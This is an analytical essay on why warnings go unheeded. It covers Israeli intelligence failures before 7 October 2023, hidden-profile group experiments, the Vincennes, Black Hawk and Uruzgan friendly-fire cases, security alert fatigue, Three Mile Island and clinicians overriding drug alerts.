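Fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack, Hamas, the Islamist group that had governed Gaza since 2007, broke through Israel's border fence at 6.29 a.m. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports the military's finding that about 5,500 attackers crossed through 114 breaches. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

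The official record is still incomplete. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their main inquiries in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, released a summary of its own inquiry a few days later. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman published a review of the military's inquiries. Ynetnews reported that the panel rated five of the inquiries "red", including the one into the night before the attack, and found that investigators often lacked expertise. The military declared its investigations finished on 4 October 2026. No state commission of the kind that investigated the 1973 war has examined the attack. Karmel reports a preliminary Knesset vote of 65 to 50 in favour of creating one, in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures*.

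Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) quotes a summary in which the IDF acknowledged an incorrect assumption that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war". Intelligence officials thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. After an 11-day war in May 2021, they also believed Israel had deterred it.

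Military intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan to break through the Gaza Division, and called the plan Jericho Wall. JNS reports that intelligence obtained it in 2022, while Ynetnews' *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* gives 2018. The 2018 date probably refers to an earlier version and the 2022 date to a fuller one. Both outlets report that officers dismissed the plan as unrealistic. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff on the day of the attack, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war.

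One member of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had taken the plan seriously. She is known publicly as V., and she wrote to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that Hamas was practising the plan and that it no longer existed only on paper. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that a colonel in the division praised her analysis but called the scenario imaginary. JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports that the current chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate at the conference on 4 October 2026 and praised her "intellectual courage".

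The evidence about the field observers is less complete. These soldiers, most of them young women, watched the border through cameras. Survivors and relatives told journalists that the observers had reported training, digging and men studying the fence for months, and that their superiors dismissed the reports. Israel National News' *10/7 inquiries* reports a narrower official finding, that on the eve of the attack the Gaza Division did not interpret unusual movements on the border as preparations. This confirms the misreading but does not establish who heard the earlier reports or how they responded.

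### The last night

The first signs of the attack came at about 9 p.m. on 6 October. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises the military's inquiry into the hours that followed. Military intelligence and Southern Command received five signs, including dozens of Israeli SIM cards coming on in Gaza and suspicious activity in Hamas's rocket units. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, usually that the same thing had happened before. They also supposed that Hamas was nervous because leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might kill the group's leaders. Other signs were reassuring. The border had been so quiet that Friday that one duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report.

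Shin Bet was less sure. Michigan Public (2025), citing the agency's summary, reports that 45 SIM cards came on gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. The agency warned in a message that this, with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". Its agents discounted the cards because a similar number had come on at the same time a year earlier. At 4.30 a.m. the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a team went south to prepare for a possible infiltration. He therefore understood that the signs might mean an attack, but the precaution was far too small for the one that came.

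Three generals made the military's assessment that night: Halevi, Yaron Finkelman of Southern Command and Oded Basiuk, the head of operations. They did not raise the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers, 157 of whom died the next day. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, knew about the signs but did not take part in the assessment, and nobody briefed the air force commander. The offices of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the defence minister heard of the developments, but the military secretaries did not wake either man.

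Officers also deliberately kept the signs from troops at the border. Hamas watched Israeli movements, and a sudden alert might have shown it which of its communications Israel could intercept. The inquiry concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources.

Press accounts add less authoritative details. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the air force noticed irregular activity in Gaza and told military intelligence, which did not tell the air force about the SIM cards. Israel National News reported that Haliva rejected a request for an assessment meeting. Anews' *Netanyahu blocking inquiry into Oct. 7 events, says former Israeli intelligence officer* (September 2026) relayed a claim by unnamed security officials that Netanyahu had received warnings and not shared them with the intelligence agencies. If that is true, the agencies' fixed beliefs cannot explain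 why they lacked those warnings.

### Belief or missing pieces

The military's investigators blamed a "rigid mindset" for that night. They also thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. These are different faults, because officers who see only fragments can reach a low estimate without being rigid. If each of five independent signs triples the odds of an attack, an officer who starts at 1% should end at 3% after seeing one sign, 8% after two, and 71% after all five. A former commander of Unit 8200, interviewed by Yaakov Lappin in *'There was no focal point on Oct. 7'*, also considered the lack of a central alert mechanism critical.

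The generals had only part of the information, so their decision is weaker evidence of belief persistence than it first appears. Halevi had never heard of Jericho Wall. A commander who knew that Hamas had a detailed plan to overrun the Gaza Division would have put the chance of an attack well above 1% at the start of that night. It is unclear why the plan had not reached him, but officers who think a plan is unrealistic have little reason to send it up. A fixed belief at one level can therefore keep facts from the level above, where a commander may reason sensibly from too little information.

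The argument from precedent may also be weaker than it looks. SIM cards had come on before and nothing had happened, so a few dozen more seemed to be weak evidence. But Shin Bet's harmless precedent dates from October 2022, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the military learned during the war that Hamas had come close to a mass invasion that month, as well as in April 2022 and April 2023. The SIM cards and the near-invasion may have been unrelated, but if they were connected, the agency was reassured by an event that should have frightened it. Analysts in 1973 may have made the same mistake about May, if Sadat had really postponed an attack.

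Investigators disagree about how much Israel knew in 2023. According to Lappin, the Turgeman panel found that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". In *The Perfect Storm*, retired intelligence general Yossi Kuperwasser likewise blames a false conception, not missing information. In *Between Two Failures*, Bar-Joseph argues that 1973 was mainly a failure of assessment, but that 2023 was to a large extent also a severe failure of collection. The military's own inquiry supports him, because Unit 8200 had deliberately followed senior Hamas leaders and not lower-ranking commanders. Israel therefore knew a great deal about what Hamas wanted to do and could do, but much less about when it would act. Collection was poor partly because few people expected a mass attack, but when a fixed belief keeps reports from being collected, there are no correct reports to explain away.

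### What "belief" explains

Attributing these failures to a fixed belief can be circular. People who misjudge an attack have by definition believed something false, so naming the belief adds nothing unless the belief explains facts that the error alone does not.

The concept of 1973 explains more. Officers had stated it before the reports arrived, and it implied which reports they would discount and why. They would dismiss a Syrian build-up unless Egypt was also going to war, and an Egyptian one unless Egypt had the aircraft they thought it needed. The assessment of 2 October and Shalev's documents closely fit that prediction. Random carelessness would have led analysts to overstate the threat as well as understate it, and noise would not have led them to describe the Syrian preparations in detail before dismissing them.

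The evidence for 2023 is mixed. A fixed belief explains the treatment of Jericho Wall fairly well, since officers had the plan and a colleague's warning that Hamas was rehearsing it. It explains less about the last night, when people without a doctrine about Hamas might also have pointed to precedent. Israel's leaders had also written down fewer of their assumptions. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) found that the country had no formal national security concept and held Netanyahu responsible. Without that record, it is harder to tell whether officers bent the evidence to fit a belief or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

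Dissenters such as Siman-Tov in 1973 and V. in 2023 are useful evidence because they show that someone with similar reports could read them differently. But a large intelligence service will usually contain someone who predicted whatever happened, and hindsight makes that person easy to find. The number of dissenters therefore matters more than the existence of one. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, reports Bar-Joseph's view that Zeira overrode many dissenters in 1973, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. If so, replacing the directorate's head might have been enough in 1973 but would have done little in 2023, even though military intelligence had by then kept a devil's-advocate office for decades.

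Both beliefs had also been right for years before they failed. Sadat had been waiting for aircraft, and Hamas had often held back from a wider war. Analysts who abandoned the concept in 1971 would have been wrong, and no inquiry would have examined their mistake. To know how often a fixed belief misleads an intelligence service, researchers would need to count how often holding on to one was correct, and no inquiry has done that. They would also need a better account of how officers handled the Jericho Wall plan, which the Turgeman panel concluded the military had still not adequately investigated, according to Israel National News.

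## Why a shared display does not give a shared understanding

On the night before the Hamas attack, several Israeli headquarters each held some of the warning signs, and the military's investigators thought that a single authority with all of them would probably have issued an alert. An obvious remedy is to put every sign on a shared display. Both this remedy and the tenets of network-centric warfare rest on the hope that people who see the same data will understand the situation in the same way.

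A common operational picture avoids the loss of information that occurs when reports are relayed, but it can still fail when all its data are correct, because people with different jobs read it differently. When a symbol for enemy engineers appears beside a bridge, an operations officer may think of explosives, while a logistics officer checks only that the road is open. In DARPA's MDC2 battles, too, commanders could see the same picture without having a common intention.

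A shared display can also fail because each person looking at it assumes that someone else has checked it. Suppose three officers examine a doubtful symbol, and each would catch a mistake 80% of the time. If they check it independently, all three will miss the mistake only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third officers trust the first instead of checking, the mistake will get through 20% of the time.

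### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

Psychologists have studied a related problem using a hidden profile, a set of facts divided among the members of a group so that each member's share favors the wrong choice, while all the facts together favor the right one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students read about three candidates for student president and then choose one in groups of four. Candidate A was the best by design, with eight good points and four bad ones. Candidates B and C had four good points and four bad ones each, and the remaining facts were neutral.

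In 18 groups, every member read everything. In another 38, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. In 21 of those 38, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members of each group still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Members handed in their descriptions before the discussion, so they had to work from memory.

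The fully informed groups chose A 83% of the time, and the groups with divided information chose him 18% of the time. Talking did not help, and in the 21 groups where the facts favoured B, support for A fell from 25% of members before discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to exchange more facts if some members initially preferred B and others C, but those groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A despite divided information included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

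Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, a fact that n members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the groups that leaned towards B would hear 2.4 of A's eight good points and three of his four bad ones. They would hear three of B's four good points and 1.2 of his four bad ones. B would look better even if nobody hid anything. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the formula leaves out people's tendency to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which Stasser and Titus thought made the problem worse.

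Lu, Yuan and McLeod later confirmed the pattern in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, and groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. The cause is less certain. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes list information overload and biased memory among the other explanations. In *Information Sharing for Collective Sensemaking*, Tang, Lebiere and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to revise their first idea as facts arrive piecemeal, even if their teammates pass everything on.

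The groups that saw everything in these experiments usually chose well, but a shared display shows only the facts that somebody puts on it. Any fact left off is unshared, and the group will probably neglect it while discussing what is on the screen.

Military crews have some advantages over groups of students. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that when clues to a mystery were divided among group members, groups whose members knew each other identified the culprit more often than groups of strangers. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* proposes that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe their task has a provably correct answer. Yet in 1988 an experienced crew misjudged whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, even though that question has a correct answer.

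### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose sensors were working well, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered and reported.

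| | Ship's tapes, at firing | Ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | code 6760, in a mode that any aircraft can use | code 6675 in that mode, and code 1100 in a mode the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The missiles hit only about seven minutes after the first radar contact. The Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

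The misidentification began when an operator selected the airliner at take-off and left his transponder reader aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The airfield also served the military, and Fogarty concluded that the reader had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the ship's large shared screens, so everyone who looked at them saw the same wrong identification.

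The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so each operator had to read it from a small panel on his own console. The petty officer who reported the descent had a panel that would have shown a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, but Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Three others on watch supported him, though it is unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

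The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the report against the panel in front of him. He passed it on without checking because he knew the men and "had no reason to doubt them". The captain, Will Rogers, had his own screen set to the gunboats. He did not normally read altitudes himself because he thought his operators were better trained to do it. This was the reverse of automation bias, since the officers trusted people who contradicted a machine that was right.

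About three minutes before the Vincennes fired, one man saw the aircraft slowly climbing and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nothing changed. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two men thought the aircraft was a pilgrimage flight and remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. The admiral who approved the Vincennes's request to fire had no usable data link, so he had to rely on the ship's identification of the aircraft.

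According to a rival account, repeated in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, Rogers asked about the airliner using its old track number. The system had reassigned that number to an American jet that was descending, so the answer he received was correct for that jet but not for the airliner. Fogarty found no case of two aircraft carrying the airliner's number at once, but Rogers could still have asked about the old number. Fogarty's timeline shows that by then the old number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, which is close to the speed the ship later reported for the airliner. The tapes do not show what Rogers or his adviser had selected on their consoles, so the account is possible but unproven.

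The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, had not answered warnings, and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. He also pointed out that nobody can double-check every report in a battle, but he agreed that an officer should confirm one that changes the tactical picture just before the captain fires. In this case a glance would have been enough. The Vincennes case is therefore clear evidence of a comprehension gap, but weaker evidence that closing the gap would have saved the airliner.

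### The helicopters that the controllers knew about

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone under the watch of an AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's investigative office, the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots told the AWACS twice that they had contacts they could not identify, but nobody on board the AWACS mentioned the helicopters.

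The Air Force's investigation found that the controllers had labelled the helicopters on their screens earlier that morning. The returns faded when the helicopters flew among mountains, and a controller who thought they had landed removed the label shortly before the first call from the fighters. The helicopters' transponder signals then reappeared on the screens. The crew had also assigned one controller to aircraft on their way to the zone and another to those inside it, and the helicopters had stayed on the first controller's radio frequency after entering the second one's area. Each controller could see signs of the helicopters without being sure they were his responsibility.

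The pilots' visual check failed in a similar way. Each made one pass, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot identified them as Iraqi. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not say so, so the leader could take his silence for agreement.

Scott Snook, an army officer injured by friendly fire in Grenada, analysed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He compared the AWACS crew to bystanders at an emergency who each leave it to someone else to help. He also described "practical drift", in which units gradually replace the written rules with habits that suit their own work. These habits do no harm until two units have to rely on the same rule. Schrage's review of the book, *War's Coming Digital Fog*, mentions several such habits. The AWACS crew seldom trained as a team, its leaders often skipped simulator sessions, and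 planners seldom fitted the army's helicopter flights into the air force's missions. Snook concluded that the accident happened "not because something extraordinary had happened, but rather just the opposite".

Evidence in GAO's review suggests that conclusion is somewhat too forgiving. The rules required fighter pilots to report unidentified aircraft to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack. About a week earlier, the operation's director had repeated the rule orally after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots had been poor and that they saw no reason for the pilots to hurry. Drift might explain how ignoring the rule had become normal, but the pilots' superiors had noticed the problem and tried to correct it. The Air Force's investigators left the rule out of their report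 because they believed the command officer already knew about the intercept, which would mean that another person who could have intervened did not.

### From children to "military aged males"

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The passengers were civilians. They included students, shopkeepers and families taking children to visit relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

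A Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada had been following the vehicles. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes the work of analysts in Florida who were watching the same video. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) explains that an air controller with or near the ground troops normally relays messages between a drone crew and the ground commander. So the crew and the analysts shared a display, but the commander depended on other people's descriptions of it.

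According to a transcript of the crew's conversation, which became public in 2011, the crew doubted the analysts' report of at least one child and complained that the analysts were quicker to call out children than rifles. The crew later told the air controller about two possible children. He asked whether they meant teenagers or toddlers, and they settled on adolescents. He replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

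Type Investigations (2013) quotes two generals who investigated separately. Robert Otto of the Air Force wrote that the crew's faulty communications allowed adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males". Timothy McHale of the Army found that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, because the crew had led him to believe the vehicles held only armed men. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes McHale as writing that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.

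The crew and the analysts may have read the same pictures differently because they had different jobs. The crew was trying to protect soldiers on the ground, and intercepted messages suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. The analysts only had to describe what they saw. But their description was also incomplete, because they counted no women. The video was therefore ambiguous, and someone who read it well might have halted the attack out of doubt without establishing that the passengers were civilians.

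Others also had a chance to raise that doubt. Southeast Missourian's *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians* reports that McHale faulted command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed. The U.S. Air Force (2010) also pointed to failures of communication and decision-making on the ground and in the air. Even clear video did not guarantee a correct report. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that video showed women and children at the scene after the strike, but the special operations headquarters initially refused to report that civilians had probably died.

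### What shared displays do well

These inquiries examined disasters, so they cannot show how many mistakes shared displays prevent. In 2005, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied more than 12,000 sorties from US Air Force exercises in the 1990s. In daylight, F-15 pilots with only voice radio shot down about three opponents for every aircraft they lost. With Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot where the other aircraft are, they shot down about eight. The kills were simulated, and the ratio does not measure whether pilots would have fired on an unexpected friendly helicopter. But the improvement is large, and the pilots were flying the same type of fighter that shot down the Black Hawks.

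Displays probably help more with facts that mean the same thing to everyone, such as an aircraft's position, than with judging what someone intends. Schrage goes further and argues that better information will produce more disagreement. His example is financial trading, where people see nearly the same data and there is still a seller for every buyer. The comparison is weak because two traders can agree about a price and still have different reasons to trade. The men on the Vincennes disagreed about a fact, whether the airliner was climbing, rather than about values.

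The display's design also matters. During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force tracked German raids with counters on large map tables. The plotters changed the colour of new counters every five minutes, so that a controller could see at once which positions were out of date. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe recommended finding a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

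In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, uses the Battle of Britain as an example of success. He credits a well-organised system and a fairly stable problem, since the RAF knew roughly where the bombers would come from and what it had to do about them. When the problem changes faster than the official system, Lindsay finds that users repair the system themselves by correcting bad data, building their own spreadsheets and writing software. For example, American pilots who found the official mission-planning computers too cumbersome helped develop FalconView, a mapping program that ran on ordinary PCs.

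Such repairs help explain why imperfect systems work as well as they do, but they can also cause the practical drift Snook described. A unit that adapts its map to its own work may leave out something its neighbours need, and two units with different homemade maps no longer see the same information. Lindsay therefore recommends that managers support users' repairs and bring the useful ones into the official system, as the US Air Force eventually did with FalconView.

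## Alarms that nobody acts on

The crew of the Vincennes had to look at a display to learn that the airliner was climbing. An automated monitor is a program that reads activity and sends people alerts or summaries, which is meant to save them from having to check for themselves. Hospitals use such programs to warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions, and companies use them to watch their networks for intruders. In many of these places, people dismiss most of the alerts, including some that are correct.

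### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a company's network carries a million sessions a day, and an intruder is behind one in 10,000 of them. A program flags 99% of the bad sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. That means it flags 99 of the 100 bad sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 1% of the day's 10,098 alerts are true. A team with time to read 500 alerts, picked at random, will see about five true ones (500 × 99/10,098 = 4.9) and leave the other 94 unread.

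Each alert is still strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 99 (99% divided by 1%). But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to 1 to 101.

The base rate, the share of sessions that are bad, limits how much a better detector can help. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alert a day. To make half of the alerts true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%, which is as low as the base rate. The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events, including misbehaviour by AI agents. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described the problem for intrusion detection around 2000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main causes of overload.

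True attacks can make up an even smaller share of alerts than in the example. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected alerts from a working security operations centre, the office where analysts watch an organisation's network for attacks. According to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alerts, or one in 10,000, came from true attacks, compared with about one in 100 in the example. A team reading 500 alerts a day at random would find a true one every 20 days on average. The figure comes from a single centre, and not all the other alerts were mistakes. Some reported attempted attacks that failed, and others correctly reported something the organisation had chosen to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs.

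The volume of alerts is also hard to keep up with. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe 15,060 alerts that one tool produced in a week at a real company, all from six detection rules. Spending five minutes on each would take about 31 people working full time, and the company ran other tools as well. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that some kinds of rule, such as those that do not distinguish a successful attack from a failed one, cause far more work than others. Rules that look for broad signs of an attack in order to catch more also add significantly to the work.

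### Choosing which alerts to read

A team that can read only 500 alerts will find more true ones if it chooses them well. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which judges an alert partly by what else happened around it. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data may each be harmless, but together on one computer within a day they suggest a break-in. The researchers scored each alert on its rule's severity, the number and variety of nearby alerts, its rarity, and whether it recurred on a regular schedule, as routine software tasks do.

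Each ranking's score was the probability that a randomly chosen true alert comes above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5. Across eight sets of alerts, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and ranking by a weighted combination of all the features averaged 0.92.

We cannot tell from these averages how many true alerts end up in the top 500, but we can estimate the number by assuming that the scores of true and false alerts follow two bell curves of equal width. A second check might do even better. If another program examined every alert and passed on 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about 94 true alerts and 500 false ones would remain.

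| How the team picks 500 alerts to read | True alerts it finds, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| At random | about 5 |
| By severity (0.72) | about 20 |
| By the combined ranking (0.92) | about 60 |
| At random, from those that pass the second check | about 79 |

The real gains would probably be smaller, because four of the five networks behind the eight datasets were test networks and the attack on the fifth was simulated. The second check also helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the original detector's. If both programs mistake a nightly backup for data theft, the team will receive a false alert that appears confirmed. Some companies that adopted risk-based alerting report far fewer alerts, 80% fewer in one case, but that is an improvement only if the missing alerts were false.

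### Tired, distrustful and over-trusting readers

Even an alert that someone reads can fail, because people respond differently depending on what they have been watching. The term "alarm fatigue" is often used for three different changes in how people respond.

A decline in vigilance is the loss of attention during a long watch for something rare. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a clock face and reported its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This decline depends on time spent watching, so a break helps, and it can occur even if no alarm has ever been false. It is less well measured among security analysts. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift, but the evidence they cite is mostly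 what analysts and other practitioners say they have noticed.

People learn to distrust an alarm that has often been false. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, the share of alarms that most participants answered roughly matched the share that were true. If a quarter of alarms are true and nobody can tell which, someone who answers a quarter of them at random will miss about three-quarters of the real emergencies.

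When real attacks are rare, people may also have trouble learning to recognise them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which volunteers practised judging simulated network alarms. Real attacks made up 52% of the practice alarms for some and 12% for others. Everyone then judged a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised with frequent attacks caught more of the real ones and mistook fewer false alarms for attacks. Distrust alone would have made the 12% group report fewer attacks, both correctly and mistakenly, so they had probably seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

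Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's advice, or the absence of a warning, without checking. It comes from the aid's good record. In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks and their manual work competes for their attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished two errors that can follow a run of correct performance. A pharmacist might accept incorrect advice and hand out the wrong drug because the program recommended it, or might assume a prescription is safe and skip the allergy check because no warning appeared.

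It is often reasonable to take the lack of an alert as a sign of safety. In the network example, only one of the 989,902 sessions without an alert is bad. But the program's designers can measure its detection rate only on attacks they know about. It could, for example, miss half of the attacks of a new kind. If someone has switched an alarm off, the lack of an alert is no evidence of safety, as with Israel's listening devices in 1973.

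A company that removes most of its false alarms therefore gives its analysts less reason to distrust alerts and ignore them, but more reason to rely on the system and stop looking when there is no alert (automation bias).

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A large part of the reactor's core melted, though little radiation reached the public.

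A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, meaning the control system had sent the signal to shut it. Nothing on the panel showed directly whether the valve had shut, and the operators assumed that it had. They also cut back the emergency cooling, because a gauge led them to believe that the system held too much water when it was actually losing water.

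More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. The operators were used to working with alarms lit. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission, the official inquiry, that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. The inquiry also found that many instruments were out of calibration and that a maintenance tag hid an indicator light for one of the emergency water valves.

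One reading did point to the open valve. The pipe beyond it was much hotter than it should have been, and the plant's emergency procedure treated a temperature above 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But the operators thought this valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to high readings and discounted the ones that morning. They had good reason to distrust the earlier readings, which were around 200°F, but these were around 280°F.

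Bad information was part of the problem, because the light misled anyone who did not know exactly what it measured. But the hot pipe and the rising pressure in the tank that collected the escaping water supported the right conclusion. At 6.22 a.m. the crew closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. If the supervisor worked it out from the same instruments, that is strong evidence that the crew failed to understand the information they had, though a lucky guess would be much weaker evidence.

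The President's Commission held that the operators' actions were the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training and procedures and the design of the control room, and concluded that so many deficiencies made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

### What doctors do with warnings

Prescribing software logs each warning and what the doctor did next, so hospitals can count how often doctors override warnings. Nobody could make such a count at Three Mile Island. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also reports some override rates above 90%. It warns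 that overriding can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss true alerts too.

The type of alert matters a great deal. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers about 124,000 alerts at one specialist hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0% (517 of 52,146). Mandatory alerts may leave doctors little choice, so the higher rate does not prove that doctors read them more carefully.

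A high override rate also doesn't prove that doctors are making mistakes. Suppose two hospitals each produce 1,000 alerts, of which 100 matter, and doctors at both override 900. Doctors at the first hospital accept exactly the 100 that matter, while doctors at the second accept 100 at random and miss about 90 of the important ones. Both hospitals have the same override rate, so someone would have to review the overridden alerts to tell them apart.

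A 2014 study by Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors at outpatient clinics had overridden just over half of their medication alerts. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined appropriate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic centre that reviewed its own alerts and found 92% of them clinically insignificant. Each admission produced an average of 48 alerts, of which about four mattered.

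Some alerts are also badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that fires when a doctor opens the review of a patient's medicines before the pharmacists have finished their part. Another, about suicide risk, responds to a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list rather than to the reason for admission. Dismissing these alerts is usually right.

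More recent counts suggest that many overrides follow some thought. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, or about 60%. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses if the doctors followed through, but choosing a reason from a list is also a quick way to dismiss an alert.

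*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides better evidence because it does not depend on the doctors' stated reasons. The alerts concerned common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of them. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such drugs before, but only 4% for patients who had not (37 of 949). Doctors who dismissed alerts out of habit would have treated both groups alike. Earlier use without trouble is some evidence that a patient can take the drug, though it does not rule out later harm.

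The yearly override rate for these alerts also stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend, so distrust does not seem to have built up. But the alerts were fairly rare, and doctors who see dozens a day might respond differently.

### When ignoring most alerts is correct

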